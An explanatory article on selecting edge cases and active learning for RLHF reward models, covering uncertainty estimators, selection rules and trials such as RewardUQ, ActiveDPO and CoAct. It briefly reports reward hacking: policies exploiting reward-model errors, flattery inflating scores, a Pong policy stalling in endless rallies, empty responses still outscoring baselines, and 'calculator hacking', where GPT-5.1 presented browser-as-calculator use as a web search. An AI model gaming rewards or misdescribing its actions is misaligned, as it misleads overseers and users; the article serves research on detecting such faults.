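# Choosing edge cases to test and improve AI reward models and evaluations

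## What is a diagnostic set, and why not sample at random?

A diagnostic set is a collection of prompts or responses that someone has picked because they are likely to reveal faults in a language model or in the tools that grade it. They need not be typical. Developers build such sets because a popular model answers many millions of prompts, and people can carefully read only a small fraction of the answers. If they chose that fraction at random, most of the answers they read would be fine, although the sample would be representative and they could draw it without a theory of where the faults are.

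### Reward models, rubrics and judges

Much of the grading feeds a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. This record is called a preference comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The person preferred the other response, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give any response a single score. The developer then trains the language model itself, called the policy in this setting, to write responses that score highly.

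The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to another score.

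A reward model stands in for the people whose choices it learned from. Where its scores are wrong, training pushes the policy towards the error, and the score can keep rising while real quality falls, a problem called over-optimisation. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but Liu and colleagues still list exploitation of reward-model weaknesses among the method's main limitations.

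Other grading relies on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a response to meet, and often on a judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. Rubrics and judges have faults too. For example, HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI runs on its models, grades by rubric, so a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, reports a higher raw HealthBench score for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-5, 64.2 to 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers are nearly 50% longer. Correcting for length reverses the ranking, with GPT-5 ahead 57.7 to 50.9.

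### Three reasons to pick a case

An acquisition function is a formula that ranks unlabelled cases by how useful a label is likely to be. Most favour one of three kinds of case: those the reward model is uncertain about, those with extreme scores, or those unlike the training data.

One reason to choose a pair for labeling is uncertainty about which response is better. For example, a user wants a text message telling the landlord that the heating has failed again, and the policy offers a polite draft and a blunt one. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about which draft is better, the existing labels have not settled the question, and one more might. The Bradley-Terry formula also favors labeling uncertain pairs, because the information a label gives about the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. That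 product is 0.25 for a tie and just under 0.05 when p is 95%, so, other things being equal, a label on the lopsided pair gives about a fifth as much information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from this intuition and directs labels to near-ties. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a predicted tie may simply be a pair that people find hard to choose between, and that telling this apart from missing knowledge is a separate problem.

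An extreme score is a different kind of warning. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is any good, and the policy writes a hundred answers. The top-scoring one opens with three sentences of praise. It may be the best answer, but if the praise itself raised the score, further training will produce much more of it. A curt answer near the bottom that correctly notes that the rent exceeds the revenue would expose the same fault.

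Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and those it receives later. Suppose a user asks about a family recipe in a mixture of Tagalog and English. If nearly all the preference comparisons were in standard English, a reward model will still score the response, and several reward models may well give it the same score. Their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right, because none of them was trained on relevant examples.

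*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) combines all three reasons in one method. Its experiments used small simulated worlds, including a navigation task and a car-racing video game. In each round, the algorithm generated four short stretches of behaviour for a user to label: one on which several reward models disagreed most, one with the highest predicted reward, one with the lowest, and one as unlike the earlier examples as possible. The high-reward examples were meant to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly. The low-reward examples added dangerous states that would otherwise have been scarce in the training data. The novel examples helped most at the beginning, before disagreement between the models was a reliable measure of uncertainty.

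The trolley problem illustrates the argument against relying on ordinary cases. Suppose one person believes the driver should always save the greater number, and another believes it is wrong to steer the trolley into anybody. They agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or there are fewer people on the track ahead than on the other. A developer could not tell from a thousand such cases which principle the labels follow. The developer needs cases with more people on the track ahead and at least one person on the other, which hardly ever come up in ordinary data.

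In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues' agent never entered an unsafe state. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time, because their reward models had not learned to recognise any unsafe states. The users were simulated and never gave a muddled answer, so we can infer little about chat models from the size of the gap. The cause of the failures is more likely to apply to chat models, because a reward model cannot learn about a danger that never appears among its examples.

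### Finding faults and counting them

People grade model outputs both to find faults they can repair and to measure how often faults occur. A repair may be a new label, a reworded rubric or a clearer rule. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call these two purposes "intertwined goals" of developers' pre-release tests. But the two purposes favor opposite ways of choosing cases, and simple arithmetic shows why.

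If a fault occurs once in every 1,000 prompts and a developer can grade only 500 responses, a random sample has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of missing it. The developer would need about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once, and around 10,000 to collect ten examples, enough to begin to see a pattern.

Suppose the developer instead selects 500 prompts by a rule that raises the fault's frequency to 2%. The set will contain about ten examples of the fault, and the chance of missing it is roughly one in 24,000. This is a far better use of the money for repairing the fault. But anyone who reads the 2% as the rate at which users meet the fault will overestimate that rate by a factor of twenty. Dividing by twenty would correct the error, but usually nobody knows that factor. Some sampling schemes make the correction possible by recording each prompt's chance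 of being selected.

The random sample measures the rate better, though still imprecisely. Its estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over repeated samples. But any single sample of 500 can only give 0%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, so it can't give the true rate of 0.1%.

The gap in real tests can be much wider than twentyfold. OpenAI graded GPT-5.5 on difficult conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. It scored 0.822 on harassment, so about 18% of its responses broke the rules. OpenAI also had the model respond to a broadly representative sample of recent user conversations, and estimated from those responses that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The failure rate on the difficult conversations is about 300 times higher. OpenAI described this estimate as experimental and sometimes significantly biased,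 but even if it were ten times too low, the rate on the difficult conversations would still be about 30 times higher.

Later estimates leave the number uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for the largest model in that family, about a sixth of the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI changed its simulation method between the two cards and warned that the rates it now measured for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the earlier card's estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again warns that error rates on the deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

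A model that does better on a hard set may not do better in use. Williams and colleagues tested this across several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using types of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. A uniform sample of past conversations, answered afresh by the new model, predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The hard prompts, also drawn from real conversations, predicted it in only 7, about as often as chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and all of them come from one company's models.

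Random sampling can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at faults that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of a million, so if it is dangerous, testers have to look for it deliberately.

The two purposes also don't map perfectly onto the two ways of sampling. When OpenAI searched its simulated traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, it found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. A targeted set would probably have missed this, because it covers only faults that somebody has thought of or that have happened before.

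### Select, label, update, select again

Letting the learner choose its own examples is called active learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models, the committee, on the same data and asking next about the case on which they disagreed most. One of its two test problems was the high-low game, in which the learner must locate a hidden threshold by asking whether given points lie above or below it. Twenty questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to about a millionth of its original width, while twenty questions at random points leave, on average, about an eleventh. The paper showed that error falls exponentially with the number of queries when the committee chooses them, but only as an inverse power when they are random. These were toy problems, and human preferences are much messier.

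IEEE's *Active learning* describes the most common arrangement, in which the developer starts with a pool of all the unlabelled candidates. The current model ranks the pool, people label the top candidates, and the developer retrains the model on the enlarged data. The new model then ranks the remaining candidates, and the process repeats. The same loop works for a rubric or a written rule, except that the developer edits the text instead of retraining the model.

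*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this loop to reward learning with large neural networks, following smaller experiments by others. The policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. To choose the pairs, the researchers trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they planned to show, and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. The policies kept training in the meantime, which added new behaviour to the pool. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did.

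Selecting cases again matters because the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what was missing. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endlessly repeating rallies. The labellers could not have seen this behaviour in early clips, because the policy was not yet good enough to produce it.

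Researchers now use similar loops for language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that chooses which pairs of responses to label under a fixed budget, and reports that it produces better reward models and policies than fixed rules for choosing pairs. The pipeline selects only responses, and the paper leaves selecting prompts to future work.

Whether the selection step helps is less settled than the loop's popularity suggests. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs using a measure of uncertainty they called "a crude approximation", and in some of their tasks this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

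## How is a reward model's uncertainty measured?

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, with no measure of how reliable that score is. A predicted tie can therefore mean either that people disagree about which response is better or that the model has had too little data to tell them apart. A new label is worth collecting only in the second case, because the model still has something to learn.

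### Divided people and missing data

Suppose ten reward models each predict a 50% chance that a person prefers the polite draft of the message to the landlord over the blunt one. The models agree that people are evenly split, so one more vote would add little information. If instead five models predict 10% and five predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but at least half of the models are badly wrong, and a few votes would help to show which.

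The split among people is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data a developer collects. The split among models is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, gives the standard way to separate them. If p is the probability that one model predicts, then

total variance of the label = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p).

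The variance across models is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. For the ten models that all predict 50%, these are 0 and 0.25. For the ten that split between 10% and 90%, they are 0.16 and 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so a method that uses only the total cannot distinguish a pair worth labelling from one that is not.

Information theory has a similar split. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy (unpredictability, in bits) of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The expected gain from a vote on the landlord drafts is 0 bits if all the models predict 50%, and about 0.53 bits if half predict 10% and half predict 90%.

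The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters most when people disagree more about some pairs than others. In a study of people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that aleatoric uncertainty varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect this is why choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% did no better than choosing at random.

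The usual way of recording preferences makes the separation harder. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same hard label. This harms calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The paper recommends keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

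*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations per comparison, so that the share of annotations favouring a response can serve as the label. Some of its reward models predict a mean score and a standard deviation for each response. This standard deviation describes noise in the judgements, so a large value alone is not a reason to collect another label.

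### From several scores to an interval

The easiest measure of uncertainty to compute is the score margin, the absolute difference between one model's scores for the two responses, which needs no extra training. But a small margin reflects total uncertainty, so it doesn't distinguish divided opinion from missing data. The model can also prefer the wrong response by a large margin, especially on a prompt unlike its training data, such as the recipe question in Tagalog and English.

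A full ensemble avoids this by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Gleave and Irving copied one pre-trained language model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values, and then trained every layer of every copy on people's comparisons. For each copy, they also gave every comparison an equal chance of being dropped or counted twice.

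Suppose five such models score the polite draft above the blunt one by 0.2, 1.0, 0.6, 1.4 and −0.2 points. Writing d for these differences and K for the number of models, the calculation is

mean: m = (sum of d) / K = 0.6

standard deviation: u = √( sum of (d − m)² / (K − 1) ) = √(1.6 / 4) ≈ 0.63

interval: m ± βu = 0.6 ± 1.26, with β = 2.

The interval runs from about −0.66 to 1.86. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those ends correspond to a 34% and an 87% chance that a person prefers the polite draft. Researchers choose the multiplier β, and an interval with β = 2 is not guaranteed to contain the true difference 95% of the time.

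It is safer to subtract one response's score from the other's before measuring the spread. Otherwise, a model that scored every response ten points higher than the others did would appear to disagree strongly with them, even if its predicted preferences were identical. *RewardUQ* measures the spread for each response separately and prevents this problem in its ensembles with a training penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. It calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

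A deeper weakness of ensembles is that models with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving tested this by training a reward model on the full dataset, treating its predictions as the truth, and using it to label a smaller set for training the ensembles. They then compared each ensemble's disagreement on a pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and only 0.36 with 42, so even in the best case disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the uncertainty estimates were sound.

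*Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports the explanation. It compared reward models trained from the same pre-trained model with reward models whose pre-training had started from different random seeds, and found that those with different seeds agreed with each other substantially less. Repeating pre-training to get a more varied committee is far too expensive for most developers, and most of the alternatives save money by sharing even more of the network among its members.

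### Cheaper estimators

An ensemble costs less if its members are small scoring heads on one shared model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble built this way on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers first trained the whole model with a single head, which multiplies each of 2,048 internal features by a weight and adds up the results. They stopped early, attached nine more heads, froze everything underneath and trained only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 adjustable parameters in total, so the ensemble takes up practically no more disk space than one reward model. But every head receives the same features. If the shared model represents a flattering answer and a helpful one in nearly the same way, no head can separate them, and the heads will probably agree.

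Low-rank adapters let the members of an ensemble vary more. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 65,536 parameters, about 1.6% of the original 4.2 million. Each member has its own adapters throughout the network, so the members can develop different features as well as different final scores, although they all start from the same pre-trained model.

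Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of internal features each time the model scores a response, and the spread of the scores over, say, twenty passes is the uncertainty estimate. *POETS* (2026), a paper on ensembles of policies, calls dropout a weak proxy for epistemic uncertainty. A good measure should start high and shrink as data accumulates, and the paper cites earlier work in which dropout did not do this.

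The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained model, but it replaces random passes with a calculation. Training finds the parameters that best fit the comparisons, and the approximation measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from those values. When the fit worsens slowly, many other settings would have fit almost as well, so the scores that depend on those parameters are more uncertain than when it worsens quickly.

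For a single linear head, the calculation is short. Let z be the list of features for a response and Δz the difference between the features of the two responses in a labelled pair. Then

H = λI + sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p) Δz Δzᵀ, and u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

H is a running total of the information collected in each direction of feature space, λ is a small starting amount, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is only one feature and λ is 0.01. Before any labels are collected, the estimated reward for a response with one unit of that feature has a standard deviation of 10. A hundred nearly tied comparisons between responses that differ by one unit reduce it to 0.2, and four hundred reduce it to 0.1.

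*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this to the last layer of a finished reward model, about 512 parameters, without changing how the model is trained. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to the weights of a low-rank adapter, which covers more of the network. *RewardUQ* uses the last layer and drops the factor p(1 − p), so that each new comparison can be added directly to H. As a result, the width of the interval depends on which pairs people have labelled, not on how they answered, so a hundred contradictory votes narrow it as much as a hundred unanimous ones.

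Zhou and Biyik's method tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of parameter space and updates it after each answer without revisiting old data. In twelve simulated control tasks, it trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models. On the one task where they checked calibration, it had the lowest calibration error, while an ensemble had the best Brier score. Most of their reward models had only two layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work for models as large as language models.

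### What RewardUQ compared

Most researchers pick one of these estimators and report how well the resulting policy or reward model performs. *RewardUQ* compares four of them: twenty small heads, eight low-rank adapters, twenty dropout passes, and the Laplace approximation on a linear head. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

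They also varied the starting model. Some runs began with Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others began with Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout took too much compute to test on models above 4 billion parameters.

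To measure accuracy, the researchers call a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Every comparison then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the prediction is right and whether it is confident. They combine these into a ranking score,

score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of each that are confident. The score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones.

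The setting α, which they fix at 0.2, can determine which model scores higher. Suppose two models each get 100 comparisons right and 10 wrong. The first is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 2 of its errors, and the second about 70 and 5. With α = 0, both score 0.20. With α = 0.2, the second model scores 0.52 and the first 0.33, even though the second is confident about half of its errors.

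Calibration has two measures. Expected calibration error groups predictions of similar probability and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. Expected bound calibration error does the same for the ends of the intervals, but counts only violations, such as a lower bound of 70% for a group in which people preferred the first response 60% of the time. Neither measure is enough alone. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no expected calibration error on this test, because the researchers count each pair in both orders. Intervals wide enough to include every observed frequency would have no bound calibration error.

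The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the small heads on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of estimator. The small heads and the Laplace approximation, which both use frozen features, improved significantly when they started from Skywork. When they started from plain Qwen 3, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the features during training. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

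The methods differed little in calibration. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, calibration error stayed below 0.1 and bound error below 0.01. Across the wider set of runs, bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

*RewardUQ* notes that most earlier work began with general-purpose models, so its result about starting points has practical value. But the Skywork models had already been trained on roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the experiments added, so part of the gain may come from more preference data. A developer moving into a new subject or language may have no such model to start from. *RewardUQ* also did not test the estimators in a labelling loop or in policy training, so it does not show whether a better ranking score leads to better choices of what to label.

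### The position of an interval

Even when the intervals are perfect, choosing which pair to label depends on more than their width. Suppose the reward model predicts a score difference of 3.0 ± 1.5 for pair A and 0.2 ± 0.5 for pair B. A rule based on width would choose A, even though A's interval lies entirely above zero and so already shows which response is better. B's interval includes zero, so either response could be better.

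Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that labels should go to pairs like B. They contrast their approach with two classical criteria that other researchers have applied to preference learning. D-optimal design chooses labels to minimise the volume of the region that probably contains the reward model's parameters. G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance of any pair in the pool. Both depend only on the widths of the intervals, not on where they lie.

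Their simpler algorithm repeatedly labels the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty", defined as

half-width of the interval − absolute value of the predicted difference.

This is how far the interval must shrink to exclude zero. It is 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5 for A and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for B, so the algorithm chooses B.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score difference | 3.0 ± 1.5 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
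| Interval | 1.5 to 4.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Chance that people prefer the first response | 82% to 99% | 43% to 67% |
| Remaining uncertainty | −1.5 | 0.3 |

Zhao and Jun prove that their algorithm can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. They consider d unrelated pairs, of which all but one have a clear winner with a score difference of 1, while the last has a small difference ε. A G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it keeps labelling the easy pairs until the hard one is settled, and the number of labels it needs grows as d/ε². Their algorithm stops labelling each easy pair once its interval no longer contains zero, and the number it needs grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

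They also present a more complex algorithm with a guarantee that holds for each particular pool of pairs. The statistical bound behind this guarantee does not hold for data chosen based on earlier answers, so people label all the selected pairs again at the end.

The experiments used three public preference datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and Nectar. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averaged over 50 random train-test splits. Zhao and Jun's method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives on the first two datasets. On Nectar it was clearly more accurate at first, but plain uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest margins, caught up later.

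Each pair in these datasets has one fixed label, so the experiments could not test what happens when repeated votes on the same pair conflict. Such conflict is the main difficulty with pair B, which may be a true near-tie. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 0.2 means that people prefer the first response 55% of the time, five percentage points above an even split. The 95% margin of error on n votes is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / n), which falls to five points at about 380 votes. Even then, the observed lead over an even split would exceed the margin only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 780 votes.

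This is the 1/ε² in Zhao and Jun's formula. Once the easier pairs are settled, their rule keeps requesting labels for the remaining near-ties. Labels on similar pairs would also narrow B's interval, so B needs the most labels of its own when no other pair in the pool resembles it. But the benefit of settling B is small. If the reward model ranks B's two responses in the wrong order, it favours the one that 45 people in 100 prefer instead of the one that 55 prefer.

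Whether B is the better pair to label therefore depends on how the scores will be used. Zhao and Jun count a pair as learned when the reward model scores the right response higher, whatever the size of the gap. Policy training often uses the size of the gap as well, and A's gap could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5. If the ± figures are two standard deviations, one vote on A has an expected information gain of about 0.02 bits and one vote on B about 0.01, so Zhou and Biyik's criterion would select A. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

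## Do labels on uncertain comparisons teach more than labels on random ones?

Researchers test a selection rule by training one model on comparisons the rule picks and another on the same number drawn at random from the same pool, then checking which model is better. In preference learning, these tests have produced conflicting results, partly because the rules differ so much. Some pick near-ties, some pick pairs with the widest uncertainty intervals, and one widely tested rule picks pairs whose scores are far apart.

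### Trials from 2017 to 2024

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing uncertain pairs with choosing random ones on simulated robots, using 700 labels per run, and on Atari games, using 5,500. The labels came from each task's true score instead of from people. By Gleave and Irving's reading, choosing the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most reduced the number of labels needed in around three quarters of the tasks. It gave worse results than random choice in some of the others.

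Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label, and over five runs none produced a significantly more accurate model than random choice did. They used a language model with 417 million parameters, trained on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each run could use 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and kept one. The first rule kept the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, and the second kept the one on which an ensemble of models disagreed most. The third, Thompson sampling, picked one member of the ensemble at random and kept the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

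Choosing the 4,096 labels more carefully may have had little room to improve the model in this trial. Even when trained on the whole pool, which had more than twenty times as many labels, the same model agreed with people's choices only about 62% of the time, 12 points better than a coin toss. Gleave and Irving also note that newly written pairs of summaries might have improved the model more than the pairs already in the pool.

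*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gains. Its rule measures uncertainty from a model's final-layer features, much as the Laplace approximation does, and selects the pairs where it is highest for labeling. In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced the human labeler, favoring positive reviews. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by this rule, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the comparisons, chosen the same way, beat one trained with a random 40% in 60% of cases.

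The second experiment by Das and colleagues used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 2,000 labels per method. The active policy again won by 60 to 40. But they had built the pool in a way that they say makes random selection more likely to do harm. They sorted about 17,300 comparisons by the gap between the scores a larger reward model gave the two responses, and oversampled the closest pairs. Pairs with scores within one point of each other made up 43% of the original comparisons and 56% of the pool. The experiment is evidence that selection helps when a pool contains too many hard pairs, which may not be true of a developer's own pool.

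Das and colleagues also prove that random selection can fail badly. Suppose a pool has 10,000 prompts, and in 9,999 of them the better response differs from the worse one only in having more of feature 1. In the last prompt, the better response has less of feature 1 but much more of feature 2, which people also value. A random sample of 100 prompts misses the last prompt 99% of the time. When it does, the reward model puts all its weight on feature 1 and ranks that prompt's responses incorrectly. A rule that selects pairs with unfamiliar feature differences finds the last prompt almost immediately.

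The proof measures a policy by its performance on its worst prompt, so random selection fails completely even though the reward model is right on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000. Whether the one error matters depends on the prompt. A developer can probably ignore an error on a request for help with a recipe, but not on a message from somebody describing a suicide plan.

### ActiveDPO and CoAct

Many newer trials use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply the score:

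implied score = β × log(probability of the response now / its probability at the start),

where β is a constant. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With β = 0.5, a response that has become four times as probable has an implied score of about 0.69.

*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs by their gradients, the changes to the policy's parameters that training on a pair would cause. It favours pairs whose gradients point in directions that earlier labels have not covered. Storing a full gradient for every pair would take too much memory, so it computes gradients only for a low-rank adapter and compresses each to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same size, because a gradient's size otherwise depends on the length of the response.

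The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarise Reddit posts and write long answers to questions. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and ActiveDPO chose 50 of them for labelling. Policies trained on these pairs earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs, although in one setting the two methods performed equally well by the last round. ActiveDPO also beat Das and colleagues' method, but that comparison is less fair because the older method did not get new responses from the policy as it improved.

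A reward model labeled the comparisons in these trials and also graded the final policies on 100 prompts per task. A policy that learned to exploit the reward model's errors would therefore have looked better.

Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. So comparisons selected for one model may be a poor choice for its successor.

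Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, worked on mathematics and physics problems, which have correct answers. The policy answered each problem eight times, and the share of answers that agreed measured its confidence. Some labels went to the problems with the least agreement. The rest went to problems on which the answers agreed but which were unlike any the policy was known to have solved, since those answers might have been confident mistakes. GPT-5, given the correct answers, labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds.

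The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the fourth round. "Entropy" means choosing the cases with the least predictable responses, and "low confidence" means choosing those with the least certain preferences.

| Model and test | Start | Random | Entropy | Low confidence | Both | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
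| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The last column overstates the effect of selection, because CoAct also trains on many pairs that the policy labelled itself. With Llama3-8B and GPT-5's labels alone, CoAct's selection reached 36.4% on GSM8K (about two points above random choice), 12.0% on MATH (no gain) and 13.5% on WebInstruct (about four points above). The combined entropy and confidence rule is a cleaner test of selection, and it beat random choice in five of the six rows.

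CoAct's selection was much better at finding errors than at teaching the policy to avoid them. On all three tests, when Llama3-8B's answers to a problem agreed but CoAct picked the problem as unfamiliar, the answers were wrong more than 80% of the time.

### Random Is Hard to Beat

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of trials in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and selection did badly. They trained four open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The policy wrote new responses throughout training, and an automated judge labelled pairs of them. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to GPT-5. Each run had 625 training steps on batches of 64 pairs, with four updates per pair, so it used about 10,000 labels. Each result is an average over three runs.

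The selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates by averaging −log(probability) over several of the policy's own responses. Entropy is high when the policy could have answered a prompt in many different ways. From the prompts it kept, the rule then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implied score.

The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's. Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. When the judge was GPT-5 or one of its smaller versions, random selection was ahead in all six combinations. With GPT-5 itself, the win rate was 54.7% for random selection and 49.0% for active selection, so the policy trained on actively selected pairs was no better than the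 starting model.

Selection also took longer, with each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy lasting 181 seconds instead of 9. How much this matters depends on how expensive the labels are. Gleave and Irving allow five minutes of a person's time for one comparison of summaries, so three extra minutes on one processor would be worthwhile if they saved even one label. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari games, people took a few seconds per comparison, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, against $25 for the computing. For labels like these, or labels from an automated judge, slow selection can easily cost more than it saves.

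Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of active selection, which was a smaller loss of general ability. Some runs collapsed, meaning that the policy lost much of its general ability while its win rate stayed high. In one, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, and the reward model still scored the empty responses above the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. On the harmlessness task with DeBERTa as the judge, Gemma-2B's average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 12.4 points under random selection and by 0.4 under active selection.

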